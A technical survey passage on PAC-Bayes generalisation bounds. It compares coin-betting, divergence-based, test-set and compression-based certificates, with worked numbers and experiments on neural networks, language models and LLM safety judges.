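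The next table lists how much each bound adds to the empirical average, with m, δ and the KL as in the running example. In the last column, the "loss" is the difference between a predictor's zero–one loss and a reference's. For every predictor under Q, it is 1 on 0.5% of the examples, −1 on another 0.5%, and 0 on the rest.

| Bound | Zero–one loss, 2% errors | Loss always 0.5 | Difference of two losses |
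|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni, best C guessed in advance | 0.0265 | 0.0704 | 0.1407 |
| kl bound | 0.0274 | 0.0722 | 0.1444 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0474 | 0.0287 | 0.0686 |
| Un-expected Bernstein, no reference | 0.0280 | 0.0783 | 0.0242 |
| Split-kl | 0.0275 | 0.0053 | 0.0228 |
| Coin-betting | 0.0274 | 0.0052 | 0.0193 |

In the first column, none of the newer bounds is tighter than Catoni's bound with a well-chosen C. To get a bound on the risk from a value in the last column, the user must add a separate bound on the reference's risk. This added bound has no KL term.

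The coin-betting bound takes the most computation. It requires every individual loss, not just the averages, and it bounds R(Q) implicitly, as the largest average of R(h) under Q that satisfies the inequality, with a separate unknown R(h) for each predictor. Finding this maximum is a convex problem, so standard solvers can handle a small finite set of predictors.

For a continuous posterior, Jang and colleagues replace the average over Q with random draws. Their guarantee for this step weakens the constraint by a factor of e. For the loss that is always 0.5, this raises the added amount from 0.0052 to about 0.014. They suggest drawing m² predictors, which is 100 million for 10,000 examples, and the algorithm repeats this for several batches. There is also no known formula for the posterior that minimises their bound, whereas the Gibbs posterior minimises Catoni's.

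The main experiments used small finite sets of parameters with fixed priors and posteriors. In these experiments, the coin-betting intervals were consistently narrower than those from McAllester's bound, the kl bound and the empirical Bernstein bound. Jang and colleagues did not include Catoni's bound in that comparison.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

Ville's inequality limits the probability that a gambler in a fair game ever reaches a wealth of 1/δ. The coin-betting bound therefore holds at all sample sizes at once. Someone can recompute the bound after each new example and stop when it is small enough. Stopping this way with a bound that holds only for a single planned m could make the failure probability exceed δ.

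For i.i.d. examples, Catoni's bound with a fixed C also holds for all sample sizes m simultaneously, without becoming looser. Each new example multiplies e^(U(h)) by an independent factor with a mean of at most 1, so Ville's inequality can replace Markov's in the proof. But C must stay the same as m grows, so the bound never approaches the empirical risk when that risk is positive.

A bound that holds at every sample size m at once and approaches the true mean must be a little wider than one that holds for a single m. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) gives the benchmark for one mean with standard deviation σ, which is σ·√(2·(log log m)/m). This benchmark comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from the true mean infinitely often as m grows. The extra factor, √(2·log log m), grows very slowly and is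 about 2.1 at 10,000 examples.

Two other recent betting results concern single means. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) designs bets for a sample size fixed in advance, which makes the resulting interval as efficient as a Gaussian one for large samples. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) treats non-negative variables with no upper bound. Its gambler divides the wealth between a risky asset and cash, which keeps the wealth non-negative and yields a lower bound on the mean.

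Variance-based PAC-Bayes bounds now appear in applied work. *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (2026) states one, then derives a simpler version by replacing the variance with the largest possible loss times the average loss. The simpler version has the mixed rate of the relaxed kl bounds, and a small variance no longer tightens it.

### Replacing the KL divergence

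All the bounds so far measure the distance from prior to posterior by the KL, because the change of measure for exponentials produces it. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use another one. With r(h) = Q(h)/P(h), they define the ZCP divergence, after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, as

ZCP(Q,P;c) = the average, over h drawn from P, of |r(h) − 1|·√(log(1 + c²(r(h) − 1)²)).

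Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most √(KL·TV) + TV. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any set of predictors, so it never exceeds 1. Their first bound holds for all posteriors and sample sizes with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + [ √2·ZCP(Q,P; √(2m)/δ) + 2 + √(log(2√m/δ)) ] / √m.

The proof writes the average gap under Q as the average gap under P plus a correction weighted by r(h) − 1. It then uses an inequality for convex functions to separate the weight from the gap, which leaves an average containing exp(m·(R(h) − R̂(h))²/4). As in the coin-betting proof, it bounds this exponential using a gambler's wealth.

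The ZCP divergence improves the order of the complexity when Q mostly agrees with P but gives a little weight to predictors that are extremely unlikely under P. Kuzborskij and colleagues give an example with two predictors, where the prior gives one of them weight p·exp(−1/p²) and the posterior raises this weight to p. As p falls, the KL grows like 1/p, while KL·TV stays below 1. Mixing a Gaussian prior with a small share of a much wider Gaussian has the same effect.

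The numerical gain is small. For p = 0.01, the KL is about 100, and at 10,000 examples the new bound adds 0.070 to the empirical risk, compared with 0.074 for McAllester's. A simpler argument adds only 0.030. Assuming the worst possible loss for the unlikely predictor adds 0.01, and applying McAllester's bound to the other predictor adds 0.020.

In the Gaussian version of the running example, Q and P hardly overlap, so TV is almost 1 and the ZCP divergence does not improve the order of the bound. The constants then make the bound much worse than McAllester's. It adds about 0.31, compared with 0.073 for McAllester's.

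This first bound has the slow rate. A second one limits the average of log W*(h), and so leads to kl and empirical Bernstein versions with fast rates. For large m, its complexity is of order

(1 + √(KL·TV)·(1 + √KL))·(log m)^(3/2),

with an unspecified constant. In place of KL it has roughly KL·√TV, but multiplied by a power of log m that is already 28 at 10,000 examples. The kl bound only adds 5.3 to the KL at that size. An improvement on Catoni's bound for zero–one losses is therefore possible in principle, for large samples and posteriors with a very small TV and a large KL. Kuzborskij and colleagues leave open whether their bounds are the best possible.

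In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) derive inequalities for a family of divergences from the data processing inequality. They apply it to any event's probabilities under two distributions, treating these as the biases of two coins. The resulting inequalities are often tighter than earlier ones for the same divergence, but the one for the KL is unchanged.

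Their PAC-Bayes bound uses a power divergence of order β > 1, which is equivalent to a Rényi divergence. It covers some unbounded losses that Catoni's theorem does not, but it has the slow rate. In the Gaussian version of the running example, with losses in [0,1], the best β is about 1.05 and the bound adds 0.11 to the empirical risk, so it improves on neither McAllester's bound nor Catoni's.

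## How tight the bounds are in experiments

Anyone with enough labelled examples can certify a predictor without PAC-Bayes by keeping some out of training and counting the predictor's mistakes on them. Experiments usually compare PAC-Bayes bounds with this test-set method. A PAC-Bayes bound lets the learner train on every example, but the bound loosens as the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior grows.

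### Test-set bounds

Suppose a classifier makes k mistakes on n examples that played no part in choosing it. If its risk is p, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution. The binomial test-set bound is the largest p for which k or fewer mistakes would still have probability at least δ:

the sum, over i from 0 to k, of (n choose i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(n−i) ≥ δ.

No test-set bound is tighter for the zero–one loss. The Chernoff bound, kl(R̂(h), R(h)) ≤ log(1/δ)/n, is a looser exponential estimate, but it also applies to losses between 0 and 1.

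With 18 test examples and δ = 0.1, the binomial and Chernoff bounds are both 0.120 for a classifier that makes no mistakes. For one mistake, the binomial bound is 0.199 and the Chernoff bound is 0.244. The kl bound with Q = P is 0.219 even with no mistakes, because it adds log(2√18) ≈ 2.1 to log(1/δ) ≈ 2.3.

### Thirty to sixty examples

Holding out examples does the most harm when the sample is small, so PAC-Bayes should have an advantage there. Foong and colleagues tested this on samples of 30 and 60 points, after tuning every part of each method as far as they could.

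Their tasks are one-dimensional. Each task uses a smooth random curve on the interval from −2 to 2, drawn from a Gaussian process, and labels each point by the sign of the curve there. They kept only tasks where the two labels are about equally common, so always predicting the same label has a risk near 0.5. A neural network takes a dataset as input and outputs a Gaussian posterior over the weights of a classifier. A similar network takes part of the dataset and outputs the prior.

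Foong and colleagues trained these networks separately for each bound, using 80,000 tasks to minimize the average bound, a procedure known as meta-learning. For Catoni's bound they also learned C, and in a further variant they learned the whole comparison function Δ. They then computed the bounds on 1,024 new tasks at δ = 0.1. These bounds are valid because the new data did not influence C, Δ or the trained networks.

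The kl bound was the loosest on average. Catoni's bound with the learned C was nearly equal to both the bound from the learned Δ and the conjectured kl bound, which no Δ can beat on average. With 40% of the data used to learn the prior, Catoni's bound was slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound at any split into training and test data. But the binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, was the tightest. John Langford had already found in 2005 that test-set bounds were tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds on datasets of about 145 examples.

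The binomial bound gave the tightest guarantee but not the best classifier. With 30 data points, its classifier was trained on only 12 and had about twice the actual risk of the PAC-Bayes classifier with the same split.

A calculation shows why the kl bound does badly at this sample size. With 30 examples, δ = 0.1, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a KL of 1, A is 0.110, eleven times its value in the running example. Catoni's bound is 0.161 with the best C (2.24), while the kl bound is 0.232. The logarithmic term is 2.4, more than twice the KL. Catoni's bound beats the kl bound for any C between about 0.7 and 7.7, compared with 0.67 to 1.13 in the running example. Foong and colleagues also had 80,000 similar tasks from which to learn a good value of C.

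Few users have such a collection, and Foong and colleagues point out that without one, the kl bound can have an advantage because it has no parameter to tune. They also compared several splits of the data without applying the union bound that a real certificate would need. It is uncertain whether their ranking carries over to harder problems, since they used only one-dimensional inputs and Gaussian posteriors. They leave open whether a PAC-Bayes bound from outside the generic theorem could reduce to the binomial bound when Q = P.

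### Certificates from compression

For a large network, a common way to keep the KL small is to compress the trained model. The user fixes a code before seeing the data and gives each model a prior probability of at least 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits in its description. The posterior puts all its weight on the compressed model, so the KL is at most b·log 2, or about 0.69 per bit. The KL of 97 in the running example corresponds to a description of about 140 bits. The certificate then applies to a single deterministic network.

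Wenda Zhou and colleagues used Catoni's bound in this way in 2019 to certify networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues tightened the method in 2022. They trained the network in a low-dimensional subspace of its weights and rounded the result to a few distinct values, according to *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026).

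Catoni's bound suits this work because A is often large. With no training errors and A = 1, its limit 1 − e^(−A) is 0.63, while the Hoeffding term √(A/2) is 0.71. At A = 2, the values are 0.86 and 1. If the empirical risk is below 1, the kl bound and the exponential form of Catoni's bound with a suitable C both stay below 1 for any finite A. A bound can therefore be non-vacuous and still be loose. On a task with two equally common labels, for example, a limit of 0.96 is higher than the 0.5 risk of random guessing.

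### Language models and other large networks

In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues extended compression certificates to language models, using a Hoeffding-type bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that such results apply to the compressed models and may not hold for the originals. The certificate for LLaMA 2, for example, covers a version with its weights rounded to 2 bits.

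Bazinet and colleagues get around this with a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original. For the zero–one loss, the original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree. So the original's risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus the probability of disagreement. The user can estimate that probability from fresh unlabelled examples. Their experiments include an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2 on product reviews. They bound the surrogates' risk with square-root bounds, including McAllester's.

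Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify language models with billions of parameters after training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. A language model picks its words at random, so the same prompt can earn different rewards. Zhu and colleagues therefore write each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and some random noise that doesn't depend on the model. With m prompts, n answers per prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, the true average reward is at least the observed average minus

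(1 + 1/√n)·√( (b·log 2 + 2·log b + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

To make b small, they first train an unrestricted teacher model and then train a student to imitate it, adjusting as little as one number in the student. The bound counts only the length of the student's description, however large the teacher was. Students kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance, with descriptions that were on average 14,796 times shorter. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the tuned models' measured accuracy and 9–51% higher than the untuned models' accuracy.

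This is a slow-rate bound. A fast rate would gain little on difficult tasks, where a model is often wrong, but it would give a tighter bound when the error rate is low. For a 100-bit update, 10,000 prompts, δ = 0.05 and enough answers per prompt to make 1/√n negligible, the square-root term is 0.064. A Chernoff-type bound with the same complexity would also add 0.064 at an error rate of 0.4, but only 0.023 at an error rate of 0.02.

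### Priors learned from data

A user can split the sample, train a prior on one part and compute the bound on the other. The prior is valid because it doesn't depend on the examples in the bound, and the posterior may still depend on all the data. But the bound uses fewer examples, so splitting helps only if the KL divergence falls by a larger factor than the sample size.

For neural networks, using part of the data to choose the prior often tightens the bound. Suppose a network has an empirical risk of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 5,000 from a prior chosen without data, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Suppose also that using half the data to choose the prior reduces the KL to 50, and that the empirical risk on the other half is still 0.02.

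| Prior | McAllester | kl bound |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without data | 0.520 | 0.448 |
| Trained on half the data | 0.096 | 0.049 |

Switching to the better formula lowers the bound by 0.07 with the original prior, while switching to the better prior lowers it by about 0.4 with either formula. The choice of formula matters relatively more when the KL is small.

Foong and colleagues cite work by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues showing that a prior trained on data can give a tighter bound than the best possible prior chosen without data, and that non-vacuous bounds sometimes require a data-trained prior. Dziugaite and colleagues also say that a test set would give still tighter bounds. In the extreme case, where the prior is the finished predictor and Q = P, the PAC-Bayes bound is a test-set bound with an unnecessary logarithmic term.

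*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* uses a prior over weights to obtain a bound of 45.2% for a linear classifier with 7,850 weights and 60,000 MNIST images. It states that for deep networks, bounds that use priors over weights stay vacuous even when the priors are trained on part of the data. That claim is too strong, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 with priors trained this way.

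Other data can also supply the prior. A compression certificate for a fine-tuned language model counts only the change from the pretrained model, so what the model learned in pretraining doesn't add to the bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies similar reasoning to prompts. There are so many possible prompts that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous when examples are scarce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform prior gives a 20-token prompt a KL of about 230. A prior that favours ordinary language and gives each token a typical probability of 1/20 would reduce this to about 60.

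### Certifying language-model judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Tom Lamb, Philip Torr and Tim Rudner certify language models that judge whether another model's output is safe. They fine-tuned five safety models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four public benchmarks, compressed the resulting weight changes, and computed each certificate on the examples used for fine-tuning.

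Their most compact method, LoRA-GT, learns one to four numbers per layer, which multiply fixed random matrices. For a model with 32 layers, one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. Earlier versions also stored a 16-bit scale for each layer, for a total of 576 bits. LoRA-GT uses one scale for the whole model, so it needs 80 bits. It gave the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss. The next table shows the range over the five models at δ = 0.05. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label.

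| Benchmark | Examples | Test error | Certificate, zero–one loss | Certificate, Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.307–0.337 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.217–0.267 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.142–0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.129–0.160 |

Standard LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that learns far more numbers, had a certificate of 1.000 in every case. On BeaverTails, its descriptions take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, too many for a certificate below 1 even with 300,000 examples. LoRA-GT's descriptions are shorter, but its test error on that benchmark was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than standard LoRA's.

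Lamb and colleagues compute the certificates with what they call a generalised Catoni bound. This is Theorem 6 of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues with the best C for each judge, so it equals the kl bound. Lamb and colleagues did not test Catoni's original bound with a C fixed in advance.

Two Hoeffding-type bounds, McAllester's and one for finite classes, were looser than the kl bound by about 0.015 on average, and the bounds of Thiemann and Rivasplata were looser by about 0.069. McAllester's, Thiemann's and Rivasplata's bounds all follow from the kl bound by algebra, so they were certain to be looser. The finite-class bound has no logarithmic term and could in principle have been tighter than the kl bound.

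The refined Pinsker inequality explains the 0.069 better than Lamb and colleagues' explanation, a penalty that scales like √(KL/m). The Hoeffding-type bounds have such a penalty too, and they did better. The refined inequality improves on the ordinary one only for risks below ¼, so Thiemann's and Rivasplata's bounds beat McAllester's exactly when McAllester's is below ¼. On the two smallest benchmarks, every zero–one certificate is above ¼.

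The next table compares the small-data example with an 80-bit judge that has an empirical risk of 0.15. Encoding the length of the judge's description brings the total to 91 bits, which gives a KL of 63 nats. The first column uses δ = 0.1 and the others use δ = 0.05.

| Bound | 30 examples, risk 0.02, KL 1 | 792 examples, risk 0.15, KL 63 | 300,567 examples, risk 0.15, KL 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity term A | 0.110 | 0.083 | 0.0002 |
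| Catoni, best C guessed in advance | 0.161 | 0.329 | 0.158 |
| Catoni, C = 1 | 0.193 | 0.329 | 0.221 |
| kl bound | 0.232 | 0.335 | 0.158 |
| McAllester | 0.328 | 0.360 | 0.161 |
| Thiemann and Rivasplata | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.159 |

C = 1 works well for 792 examples and adequately for 30. For 300,567 examples, the best C is about 0.06, and C = 1 gives by far the worst bound because it inflates the empirical risk to reduce a complexity term that is already tiny. The other formulas give bounds within 0.004 of one another at that sample size, so nearly all of each bound comes from the judge's own error rate.

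Lamb and colleagues could have tightened their certificates slightly by using the Occam bound, which has no logarithmic term and applies because each posterior puts all its weight on one judge. For the judge with 792 examples, the Occam bound and Catoni's bound with the best C both give 0.329. Foong and colleagues also state a binomial version of the Occam bound for the zero–one loss, which gives about 0.325.

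A held-out test set often gives an even tighter bound. Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with Chernoff bounds on held-out data. The Chernoff bounds were tighter than the certificates once about 10% of the two smallest benchmarks, or 1% of Aegis, was held out. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 0.03 of each other. An error rate of 0.15 on 79 held-out examples, a tenth of Egida, gives a Chernoff bound of 0.265, compared with 0.335 from the kl bound on all 792 examples. Lamb and colleagues argue that held-out bounds use up scarce data and don't show how a model's complexity affects its generalisation.

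Lamb and colleagues' certificates hold only while the prompts and the model under supervision stay the same. They also require that the judge's pretraining data not include the certification examples, because otherwise the prior would depend on the sample and the guarantee would no longer follow. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of these benchmarks being in the models' training data, but they did not train the models.
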